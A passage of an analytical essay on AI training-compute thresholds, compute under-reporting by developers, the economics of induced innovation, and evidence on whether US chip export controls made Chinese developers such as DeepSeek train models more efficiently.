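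If complying with the law cost $2 million per model, a developer would gain by cutting back only if it had planned to use less than about 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Compliance costs may therefore produce a cluster of models just below the threshold even if they are far too small to affect the largest models. The cost could be lower for a company that already has one model above the threshold, because it can reuse some of the work, such as its published safety framework.

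This calculation applies to developers that actually use less compute. A developer that leaves operations out of the count loses no capability, so the deterrent is the risk of getting caught and the penalty. Clear definitions matter because a regulator cannot easily punish a developer for choosing one of several reasonable ways to count.

### The shift to later training and inference

Reported training compute can also understate a model's capability because developers have found better uses for their compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pre-training can raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Developers have a strong commercial reason to use these methods whether or not a threshold exists.

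Suppose a developer has 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP for each new model. It used to put 95 per cent of this into pre-training, but now gets better results by putting 45 per cent into pre-training and the rest into later training. Its pre-training compute falls from 1.9 × 10²⁶ to 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a law that counts only pre-training, the new model is below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, even though the developer has hidden nothing and uses as much compute as before.

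A reasoning model can often give better answers by using more compute during inference, which means running the model after training, and none of that compute counts as training. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce a billion answers of 10,000 tokens each. These operations are inference if the developer sells the answers to customers, but the AI Act's recital would count them toward training compute, as synthetic data generation, if the developer trains its next model on the answers.

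Kumar and Manning allow for this kind of shift by assuming that the share of compute used for inference, experiments and other purposes will rise from 60 per cent in 2025 and 2026 to 70 per cent in 2027 and 2028. Such a shift affects forecasts even if no law sets a threshold. A forecaster who assumes that a fixed share of a developer's chips goes into training will overestimate its training compute, and may also underestimate its models' capabilities if they use much more inference than older models did.

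If developers move compute to new methods because they get better results, the shift should appear among developers of all sizes, including those far from any threshold and those that release models only in countries without one. It should also begin when the methods start to work well, regardless of the laws in force. Gaming should be concentrated among developers close to a threshold, and should change when the legal definition does. For example, if a law began to count reinforcement learning, a developer that had moved compute there only to avoid the threshold would have a reason to move it back, while one that had moved it for better results would probably keep it there and accept the higher count.

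The forecaster needs separate figures for pre-training, later training and inference, whether a developer has been gaming a threshold or has shifted its compute for honest reasons. A full count can correct the total if the developer has been gaming the threshold. After an honest shift, the total may already be right, but the slope of 0.79 may not apply. Mertens and colleagues estimated that slope without reasoning models, and an operation used for reinforcement learning may not improve a model as much as one used for pre-training.

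## Induced innovation and the conditions under which scarcity produces it

If a model beats its predicted score even after an auditor has counted all the compute used to train it, its developer has probably become more efficient. Most developers become more efficient every year, so this alone is not evidence of induced innovation, which means that scarcity made the developer improve faster than it otherwise would have.

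Economists first developed the idea of induced innovation to explain labour-saving machines. John Hicks argued in *The Theory of Wages* (1932) that a change in the relative prices of inputs encourages inventions "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He called these inventions "induced" and all others "autonomous". In AI, autonomous inventions make up the baseline trend, which doesn't depend on a change in the relative price of compute.

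The best-known example is American industry in the nineteenth century. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that technology advanced faster in the United States than in Britain because American workers were scarce and expensive, which gave manufacturers more reason to replace them with machines. In *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, Acemoglu (2010) compares this with Robert Allen's account of the Industrial Revolution. Allen notes that the spinning jenny and other British inventions greatly reduced the labour needed to make cotton. Manufacturers in France and India adopted them more slowly because wages there were lower, so the machines saved less money.

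Allen's example is about using inventions as well as discovering them. Similarly, an AI developer short of chips can become more efficient by inventing a training method or by adopting a known one that wasn't worth the trouble when chips were plentiful.

### The objection that firms want to cut any cost

In 1960, the economist W. E. G. Salter objected to Hicks's argument. A firm wants to reduce its total costs, and a dollar saved on materials is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. When wages rise, the firm may use known methods to replace some workers with machines, but it has no special reason to look for inventions that save labour.

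Fellner's *Does the Market Direct the Relative Factor-Saving Effects of Technological Progress?* (1962) made the same argument more formally. Suppose a firm's cheapest method uses five units of capital for each unit of labour. An invention that makes this combination 10 per cent more productive is worth more to the firm than one that does the same for any other combination. But the firm doesn't care whether the invention saves labour or capital.

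Fellner's argument assumes that firms can buy as much of each input as they want at the market price. Export controls on chips break this assumption. Suppose a developer can buy only a limited number of chips at $20,000 each, but would pay $50,000 for one more. A training method that frees 1,000 chips for other uses is worth $50 million to the developer, while cutting salaries by the $20 million that those chips cost is worth only $20 million. Rationing therefore gives the developer a reason to save compute in particular.

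Fellner also noted that a labour-saving technology that isn't the cheapest today may become the cheapest if wages rise. The same reasoning applies to a developer that starts work on compute-saving methods before an expected ban.

### Kennedy's reply

Charles Kennedy's reply to the objection, published in 1964, does not depend on rationing. He assumed that a firm faces an "innovation possibilities frontier", so that faster progress in saving one input means slower progress in saving another. Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, sets out the model. For a developer that spends a share *s* of its budget on compute, it gives:

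**rate of cost reduction = *s* × rate of compute saving + (1 − *s*) × rate of saving on other inputs**

A 1 per cent cut in compute spending saves more money when compute takes up more of the budget, even though a dollar saved on compute is worth no more than any other dollar.

Suppose a developer's researchers could improve the efficiency of either compute or all other inputs by 5 per cent a year if they worked on nothing else. If they divide their effort, the squares of the two percentages add up to 25. When compute is half the budget, costs fall fastest if they improve both by about 3.5 per cent. If the price of chips then doubles and the developer buys the same number, compute rises to two-thirds of the budget. Costs now fall fastest if the researchers improve compute efficiency by about 4.5 per cent and the efficiency of everything else by about 2.2 per cent.

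The result depends on how easily the developer can replace compute with something else. If the doubled price leads it to buy 60 per cent fewer chips, it spends 20 per cent less on them. With other spending unchanged, compute falls from 50 to about 44 per cent of the budget, and research should shift away from saving compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. When an input's price rises, its share of costs rises if the elasticity is below 1 and falls if the elasticity is above 1.

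Kennedy's model is weak because its firms choose the research that cuts costs fastest at the moment, when they should care about profits over many years. Acemoglu (2014) explains in *Localized and Biased Technologies* why economists in the 1960s could not easily correct this. A firm that doubled both its inputs and the productivity of its technology would more than double its output, so a competitive firm that chose both would always want to be larger.

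### The price of an input and the size of its market

Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change (e.g. Acemoglu 2002) avoids the problem by separating the companies that invent technologies from those that use them. An inventor has a monopoly on its invention and chooses what to work on by comparing the profits that possible inventions would earn.

Scarcity of an input has two opposing effects on the profits from inventing technology that works with it. The price effect raises them, because goods made with the input become more expensive and customers will pay more for technology that helps to make them. The market size effect lowers them, because there is less of the input for the technology to work with. A company that sells software for training AI models more efficiently, for example, could charge more per chip during a shortage, but its customers would have fewer chips to run it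 on.

Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If existing technology stays the same, Acemoglu's model implies that the reward for improving one input, compared with the reward for improving another, is proportional to:

**(relative supply of the input)^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*)**

If the relative supply of compute halves, the relative reward for improving compute efficiency doubles when *σ* is 0.5, doesn't change when *σ* is 1, and falls by 29 per cent when *σ* is 2.

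The elasticity of substitution between compute and other inputs is hard to determine for AI. A developer might make up for missing chips by hiring more people to write and check training data, which would raise the elasticity. But a large model needs an enormous number of operations however good its data are, which would lower it. The elasticity may also rise over time as developers find more ways to replace compute.

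### When scarcity speeds up progress

A developer could shift its research towards saving compute and still progress more slowly overall, because scarcity also makes it poorer. Acemoglu's 2010 article examines when scarcity leads to more advanced technology rather than just a different kind. The answer depends on how better technology changes the scarce input's marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of it. A labour shortage encourages technical advance if better technology lowers the marginal product of labour, and discourages it if better technology raises that marginal product.

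One of Acemoglu's examples has a technology that moves work from people to machines, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its supplier chooses the level:

**technology = 1 − (employment)^(1/3)**

When employment is 1/64, the technology is at 0.75 and the wage is 4. If the government sets a minimum wage of 5, employment falls by about half, to 1/125, and the technology rises to 0.80. Total output can also rise, but only if the supplier had been developing too little of the technology because it received too small a share of the benefits.

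In many standard models, a shortage of workers discourages innovation instead. The most common is the Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output is technology multiplied by each input raised to a fixed power. Doubling the technology doubles the extra output from another worker. A shortage of workers therefore always discourages progress in this model, because fewer workers benefit from each improvement.

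Compute efficiency is closest to what Acemoglu calls factor-augmenting technology, which has the same effect as having more of an input. With two inputs and constant returns to scale (so that doubling both doubles output), his condition for scarcity to encourage such technology simplifies to:

**the input's share of total cost + *σ* < 1**

If compute made up 60 per cent of a developer's costs, the elasticity would have to be below 0.4 for scarcity to make research on compute efficiency more attractive than it was before the shortage. At an elasticity of 0.5, scarcity would make this research less attractive than before, but more attractive relative to other research. The developer might devote a larger share of its research to saving compute but do less compute-saving research in total.

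Even when scarcity encourages technical advance, firms may be worse off. If they had already chosen the technology that gave the highest net output with the inputs they had, a new technology that suits scarcity will not make them richer than they were before the scarcity. An AI developer that becomes more efficient under export controls might have produced better models if it had been able to buy the chips.

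### An illustrative derivation for compute

Suppose the value of a model depends only on its effective compute, *x*, and let *A* be compute efficiency and *C* training compute:

**value = *f*(*x*), where *x* = *A* · *C***

The value of a small improvement in efficiency is *C* · *f*′(*A* · *C*), where *f*′ is the extra value from one more unit of effective compute. To see how this changes when the developer has more compute, differentiate with respect to *C*:

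***f*′(*x*) + *x* · *f*″(*x*)**

The first term is positive because an improvement applies to more operations when the developer has more compute. The second is usually negative because extra effective compute is worth less to a developer that already has a lot. Scarcity raises the return to efficiency research if the whole expression is negative, which happens when a 1 per cent fall in effective compute raises the value of an additional unit by more than 1 per cent.

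The same expression shows how the value of an extra unit of compute changes when efficiency improves, so this is Acemoglu's condition applied to compute. The table shows three possible forms of *f*. The last two columns give the value of doubling efficiency after a cut in compute, indexed to 100 before the cut.

| Value | *f*′(*x*) + *x* · *f*″(*x*) | Half the compute | A tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
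| Logarithmic: ln *x* | Zero | 100 | 100 |
| Rising power: *x*^0.5 | Positive | 71 | 32 |
| Loss falling towards a floor: constant − *x*^(−0.15) | Negative | 111 | 141 |

If value is logarithmic in effective compute, every doubling adds the same value. A developer with 10²⁴ FLOP gains as much from doubling its efficiency as one with 10²⁶, so scarcity doesn't affect the incentive to improve efficiency.

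If value is a positive power of effective compute, *f*(*x*) = *x*^*k*, as in the Cobb–Douglas case with other inputs held fixed, then doubling effective compute is worth more to a developer that already has a lot. The value of a small proportional increase is proportional to *k* · *x*^*k*, and its derivative, *k*² · *x*^(*k*−1), is positive for any positive *k*. In this case scarcity discourages efficiency research, because the developer has too little compute to make good use of the results.

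The third case uses a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls as effective compute grows, but it can't fall below a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. If loss equals the floor plus *x*^(−*k*), and value falls by one unit for each unit of loss, the expression is −*k*² · *x*^(−*k*−1), which is always negative. A developer with little compute is far above the floor, so doubling its efficiency reduces its loss by more than it would for a developer with more compute. With *k* = 0.15, a value chosen for illustration, halving compute raises the return to doubling efficiency by only 11 per cent.

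Any of these cases can arise with test scores. In the equation that Mertens and colleagues estimated, log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so scarcity does not change the value of an efficiency gain to a developer that values log-odds. If the developer values the percentage score, the effect depends on the starting score. With a slope of 0.79 and no correction for guessing, a developer whose model scores 90 per cent gains 1.9 percentage points by doubling its efficiency. If it loses nine-tenths of its compute, the score falls to about 80 per cent and doubling efficiency adds 3.5 points. For a model that starts at 20 per cent, the same cut reduces the gain from 4.1 points to 2.4.

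Companies care about revenue, which may not follow any of these curves. If nearly all customers choose the best model, a developer far behind the leaders may earn little from doubling its efficiency. Scarcity would then discourage work on efficiency, as in the rising-power case. A developer close behind the leader could gain much more.

The derivation also applies to a developer that can buy more chips but keeps its training run below a legal compute threshold to avoid the law's duties. This limit affects the developer's incentive to improve efficiency in the same way a shortage would.

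### The compute that research itself needs

The benefit of efficiency depends on compute, and researchers also need compute to develop new methods, because they have to train models to find out what works.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that research needs only compute, and that efficiency is proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.25. A developer with a fixed supply of chips then gets the most effective compute if it uses a fifth of its compute for research and the rest for training. The best split stays the same if it loses half its chips, so research compute halves, efficiency falls by 16 per cent and effective compute falls by 58 per cent. The result is the same for all three forms of *f*, because under each, the developer has a reason to get as much effective compute as possible.

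Real developers can also hire more researchers or give them more time to design experiments. Scarcity can therefore raise efficiency if developers' incentive to improve it outweighs the loss of research compute. This is more likely when new methods need little compute to develop.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute it took to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used in the original paper's experiments and recorded the speed of the hardware.

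Many innovations needed little compute. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips, or about 1/250,000 of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check that they worked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing a model's training among many chips, needed hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second.

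Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to do so in rival countries.

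These estimates probably overstate the effect of a cap in one respect, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones earlier. They understate it in other respects, because published papers leave out most failed experiments, and a method that works in a small model may need much more compute to test in a large one. The estimates also exclude methods that companies such as OpenAI and Google kept secret, and later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

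The count also gives every innovation the same weight. The half that survived a cap could account for much more than half of the total gain in efficiency if it included the transformer, or much less if the cap ruled out the most valuable methods.

Compute requirements are also growing. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4) and hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold. Computing power per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold, so falling prices explain only part of the increase. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s.

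Several large Chinese companies have enough chips for that from their H200 deliveries alone, although each must divide its chips among its products and many research projects. Universities and small companies would have more difficulty, so scarcity could concentrate efficiency research in the largest firms.

Barnett's data show that many useful methods took little compute to develop. But the data come from a period when the leading laboratories had plenty of compute, so they do not show whether a shortage makes researchers find more of these methods.

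### What the mechanism predicts

If scarcity induces innovation, developers short of chips should first shift research effort from methods that work only on very large clusters to methods that need fewer operations or less memory. The shift should depend on which resource is scarce. The H800's slow links gave developers a particular reason to reduce the data their chips exchange, while the H20's limited processing power gave them more reason to save operations.

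Efficiency should improve only after a delay. The 1933 review of Hicks in The Spectator describes a similar delay after wages rise. Employers cannot change existing machinery at once, so they save labour only as they replace it. Energy use also responds differently to prices in the short run and the long run. Casey (2017) represents this with a "putty-clay" model, in which a firm can choose how much energy a new machine will need but cannot change it later.

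AI developers can replace a training method faster than a factory can replace its machines, but they still need time to develop the new method and train a model with it. If research takes nine months and the next training run takes three, the first model to use the new method will appear at least a year after the shortage begins. If the developer has a stockpile, the shortage will begin later than the controls. A jump in efficiency a few weeks after new controls is therefore unlikely to be a response to them, unless the developer expected them and started work earlier.

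If scarcity induces innovation, efficiency gains should be largest among the developers it affects most. Comparing them with unconstrained developers helps to remove the large baseline trend. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. If constrained developers improve their efficiency 4.5-fold in a year and others improve theirs threefold, scarcity may have added a factor of 1.5.

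This comparison underestimates the effect if other developers copy the new methods. If they all did so immediately, everyone would improve 4.5-fold and the comparison would show no effect. But other developers may gain less from the methods. Acemoglu discusses a 1969 article in which Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz argued that an improvement to one production technique may do little for others. For example, a method designed for slow links between chips might only slightly help a developer with fast links.

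The gains should also last after the controls end, because developers keep what they have learned. If efficiency normally triples each year but a shortage makes it quadruple for two years, a developer ends the second year 16 times as efficient as at the start, compared with nine times without the shortage. If its progress then returns to the normal rate, it stays about 1.8 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. With the slope of 0.79, that would raise a predicted score of 50 per cent to about 55. The advantage would shrink if the researchers had given up other work that would have produced later gains.

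A developer may also stop using a method it still knows. Acemoglu's 2010 article cites the historian Mark Elvin's account of a sophisticated spinning wheel that people in fourteenth-century China used for hemp. They later abandoned it and did not adapt it for cotton, largely because labour was so cheap that the wheel was unprofitable. An AI developer that can buy chips freely again might likewise drop a method that saves compute but takes a lot of engineers' time. Its measured efficiency would fall but could recover quickly if chips became scarce again.

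## Evidence on whether chip scarcity made AI training more efficient

In theory, scarcity can either encourage or discourage work on compute efficiency. Its effect on Chinese AI developers is hard to measure because the chip controls have applied to all of them since October 2022, leaving no unaffected group in China for comparison. An earlier American export rule did leave such a group.

### Chinese manufacturers after the 2007 export rule

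In June 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of some products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after considering how useful each was to the military, how much American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. Both groups were in the same fast-growing economy, so the comparison removes much of the trend they shared.

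The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other suppliers only partly filled the gap. Their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The share of firms doing any R&D rose sharply within two years and stayed higher.

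The firms' patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 65.1 per cent, but their applications on other subjects also rose by 41.6 per cent, so they did not concentrate on replacing what they had lost. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, related applications more than quadrupled, while other applications did not change significantly. But the increase in related applications was only 0.07 per supplier per year, which implies that about one supplier in fifty applied for such a patent in a given year before the rule.

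The R&D result is less certain than the patent results. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with an unaffected one of similar size, growth and past innovation, the rise in patents was still statistically significant, but the rise in R&D was not. A third method, which used a smaller sample, found a significant rise in R&D but not in total patents. The selection of products may also be a problem, because American officials selected the products that mattered most to the Chinese military, and the Chinese government may have wanted domestic firms to develop them anyway.

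The study shows that an export rule can fairly quickly lead Chinese firms to do more research, but not that the firms became more productive. The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation eventually raised productivity. A rise in patents also would not show that compute efficiency had improved.

In AI, the equivalent of the suppliers' response is a Chinese company designing its own AI chips to replace Nvidia's, which increases the available compute, *C*, but not efficiency, *E*. The manufacturers also lost nearly all their American supply of the controlled products, while AI developers could still buy the H800 until October 2023, use stockpiled chips, and rent computing abroad.

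### Chinese AI research and open models after 2022

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers for six ways of saving resources: compressing models, more efficient fine-tuning, faster inference, more efficient training, lower memory use, and running models on small devices. After the October 2022 controls, China's output on these subjects rose relative to that of the United States.

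They plot this shift but give no figure for it in the text, and their measure makes it hard to interpret. For each subject, they subtracted the American paper count from the Chinese count and tracked how the difference had changed since the third quarter of 2022. Suppose each country starts with 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them about saving compute. If Chinese output then doubles and American output grows by half, the counts of compute-saving papers become 200 and 150. The measure rises by 50, although both countries still devote a tenth of their papers to the subject. China's AI research did grow faster over this period, so some of the shift probably reflects that growth rather than a change of emphasis.

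The counts have other weaknesses. A paper with ten authors counts ten times, so larger research teams raise a country's total. American companies that keep their methods secret lower the American total. Only one of the six subjects, more efficient training, bears directly on *E*.

Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Programmers can make their own copy of someone else's project, called a fork, to use or modify. They counted forks in the weeks around four US policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip production, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. In the series associated with China, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week, or about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks. In the series associated with the United States, they rose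 by 0.012, or about one extra copy every year and a half.

The study inferred region from the time of day, assigning forks made in the first 18 hours to China and those made in the last six to the United States. GitHub records times in UTC, so the Chinese series includes the working day in Europe and part of the American morning. If extra forks were spread evenly around the clock, the Chinese series would rise three times as much as the American one. It actually rose about twelve times as much, so the unequal periods explain only part of the difference.

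Other events may explain more of the changes. DeepSeek released V3, a leading open model, within five weeks of the December 2024 controls, and the Chinese government had been promoting open-source software for years. Jin and colleagues had no comparison group of Chinese developers unaffected by the controls, so they describe the changes as "associated" with American policy rather than caused by it. In any case, copying a project is evidence that someone wants to use or adapt an open model, not that anyone has learned to train one with fewer operations.

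### How DeepSeek trained V3

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips in 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, the usual formula gives:

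**6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP**

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts DeepSeek-V3's total at about 250 billion operations per token, 13 per cent more than the formula gives. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also describe the limits they worked under. In the version of the H800 that DeepSeek used, the links between chips in the same server ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common method that divides each layer's calculations among several chips and requires them to exchange results constantly. Because of "policy and regulatory constraints", DeepSeek also installed only about 2,000 chips, although its network design could have connected 16,384.

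Other techniques dealt with the much slower links between servers, which any large cluster needs. Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did these one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. A scheduling method called DualPipe lets them do both at once. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers instead of eight, which cut worst-case traffic between servers by at least half.

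| Technique in V3 | Did the H800's limits prompt it? | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding tensor parallelism | Yes | More operations per chip-hour |
| DualPipe | Partly | More operations per chip-hour |
| Four-server limit | Partly | More operations per chip-hour |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | No | More operations per chip-hour, less memory |
| Mixture of experts | No | More capability per operation |
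| Predicting several tokens ahead | No | More capability per operation, faster writing |
| Compressed memory of earlier text | No | Less memory when running the model |

The techniques that were most clearly responses to the controls let DeepSeek perform more operations on the same chips, which raised *C* but left *E* unchanged. A forecaster who knew only how many H800s DeepSeek had might therefore have underestimated its compute.

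The techniques that raised *E* were useful on any chip. Researchers had described mixtures of experts by 2017, and DeepSeek had already used its own version, along with the compressed memory, in V2, released in May 2024. These choices could still have been a response to scarcity, since V2 appeared a plausible 19 months after the first controls. But DeepSeek was founded in 2023, after the controls began, so nobody can check whether they changed its methods by comparing before and after.

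DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is weaker evidence of a response to scarcity, although it attracted more attention. DeepSeek made it by using reinforcement learning to teach V3 to reason step by step. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites a cost of about $294,000 for this stage, or 5 per cent of the reported cost of V3. OpenAI, which faced no export controls, had released a model of the same kind four months before R1. The method was new, so any company with a strong base model could make large gains cheaply.

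### Was V3's cost on the existing trend?

Within days of R1's release, commentators disagreed about what it showed about export controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that engineers with plentiful computing feel less pressure to use it well. Del Sozzo and colleagues likewise describe DeepSeek as an example of countering restrictions with innovation.

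CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the controls influenced which methods DeepSeek pursued, but denies that they sped up its progress. Every leading AI company, American or Chinese, was already trying to become more efficient. High-Flyer, the fund that founded DeepSeek, had worked hard on computing efficiency before the controls existed, because speed matters in automated trading. With more chips, DeepSeek might have got further. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, and had never been money.

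In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guesses that the cost of reaching a given capability normally falls about fourfold a year through better algorithms, engineering and hardware. He judges V3 to be worse than the leading American models by about a factor of two in compute. A model of V3's quality trained a year after them could therefore cost about an eighth as much (4 × 2 = 8) and still be on trend.

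Amodei's dates suggest a slightly smaller factor, because he compares V3 with American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time, and doubling this for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3. V3's $5.6 million cost would be on trend if the American model had cost $25 million to $35 million. Amodei says only that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so V3 was probably close to the trend.

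Amodei is not neutral, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek and the essay argues for stricter controls. The answer also depends on which American model V3 is compared with. Taboga cites an estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B, about 30 times the reported cost of V3. By that comparison, V3 was far ahead of the trend. But Llama needed ten times as many operations per token because Meta chose not to use a mixture of experts, so part of the cost difference reflects that choice.

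There is fairly good evidence that scarcity changed the direction of DeepSeek's research, since its engineers explain several choices by the limits of their chips. Whether scarcity also made the company more efficient than it would otherwise have been depends on how fast efficiency was rising anyway.

### Estimates of the baseline trend

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an estimate that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain, or about 3.5-fold a year, counting from the middle of their first period to the middle of their last.

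| Estimate | Gain per year | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's team in 2020 | 1.7-fold | Algorithms |
| The estimate that Gundlach and colleagues re-examined | 2.5-fold | Algorithms |
| Epoch AI, a research institute, as cited by CSIS | 3-fold | Algorithms and model design |
| Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5-fold | Gains that developers shared |
| Amodei in 2025 | about 4-fold | Algorithms, engineering and hardware |

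Suppose a developer short of chips becomes four times as efficient in a year. Scarcity appears to have contributed a factor of 2.4 if the first estimate is the baseline, a factor of 1.3 if the third is, and nothing if the last is. The last estimate is also the wrong baseline for *E*, because it includes gains from cheaper hardware, which lowers the cost of an operation without making it more useful.

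The detailed results of Mertens and colleagues suggest that even a single annual rate is too simple. Models from October 2023 to June 2024 scored 0.70 log-odds above those from the first year, and models from the final nine months scored 0.69 above them. All of the measured gain therefore came by the middle period, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some later progress. The gain also varies greatly with the sample. It was 2.2-fold and not statistically significant among major developers, but about 50-fold among the larger half of their models, mainly because the slope is flatter there.

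Another difficulty is that the gain from an algorithm may depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without certain innovations and measured how much compute each one saved. Most innovations saved less than half the compute. Together, the innovations they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain they got by multiplying the separate results. Even with estimates for untested innovations, the total gain at small scale was under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year since 2012.

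They attribute most of the remaining progress to two changes that help more at larger scale. The first was replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The second was a better balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text. Together these changes account for 88 per cent of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. They had to extrapolate a long way to get this figure, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

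If efficiency gains depend on scale, a developer short of chips has a lower baseline trend than competitors with more chips. Suppose it would normally have doubled its efficiency in a year but tripled it instead. Scarcity added a factor of 1.5, but a forecaster who assumed the threefold trend of the largest developers would conclude that scarcity had added nothing. Scarcity can also reduce efficiency directly by keeping a developer at a scale where the best methods help less.

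### Comparing DeepSeek with other developers

If scarcity had a large effect, Chinese developers should have become more efficient than American ones. Mertens and colleagues estimated each major developer's compute efficiency as a multiple of small developers' efficiency. The multiple was 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek, and DeepSeek's was not significantly different from 1.

The table, based on their regression results, shows each developer's efficiency relative to DeepSeek's. A figure above 1 means the developer got more out of each operation than DeepSeek did.

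| Developer | Country | All models | Larger half of major developers' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| 01.AI | China | 10 | 0.6 |
| Meta | United States | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Google | United States | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | United States | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | United States | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| xAI | United States | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Microsoft | United States | 26 | 1.3 |

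Neither column shows a clear Chinese advantage. Microsoft's lead over DeepSeek almost disappears among larger models, so most of it seems to come from specialising in small ones. Mertens and colleagues suggest that efficiency may be easier to improve at small scale, where developers can experiment repeatedly, but their evidence was weak. Small models can also look efficient because developers trained them on the outputs of larger models, and the formula leaves out the larger models' compute. In the last column, DeepSeek does well against Meta and the other Chinese developers and badly against OpenAI and xAI, but outsiders can only guess how much compute OpenAI and xAI used.

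These factors are averages over all of a developer's models since late 2022, so they would not show a late improvement. V3 looks exceptional. For an average DeepSeek model of that period with V3's compute, the equation predicts a score of about 31 per cent after correcting for guessing. V3 scored about 73 per cent, as if it had used roughly 180 times its actual compute. Part of this gap comes from the R1 model that served as its teacher, whose compute is not in the total. The result also depends heavily on how one counts the parameters of a mixture of experts. Entering all 671 billion in the formula would give 18 times as much compute and shrink V3's apparent advantage to about tenfold.

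V3 can be exceptional by this standard but ordinary by Amodei's, because the equation compares it with hundreds of models, many of them mediocre, while he compared it with the best American ones. Amodei's comparison is more useful here because the leading American labs had plenty of chips. If they were improving as fast as DeepSeek, scarcity is not needed to explain DeepSeek's progress.

### Chinese models released in 2026

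DeepSeek's next major model used about three times as much training compute as V3. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, although a full count would be higher. Heim and Koessler had estimated that compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and more than a year separated the two models, so DeepSeek was probably falling behind in compute.

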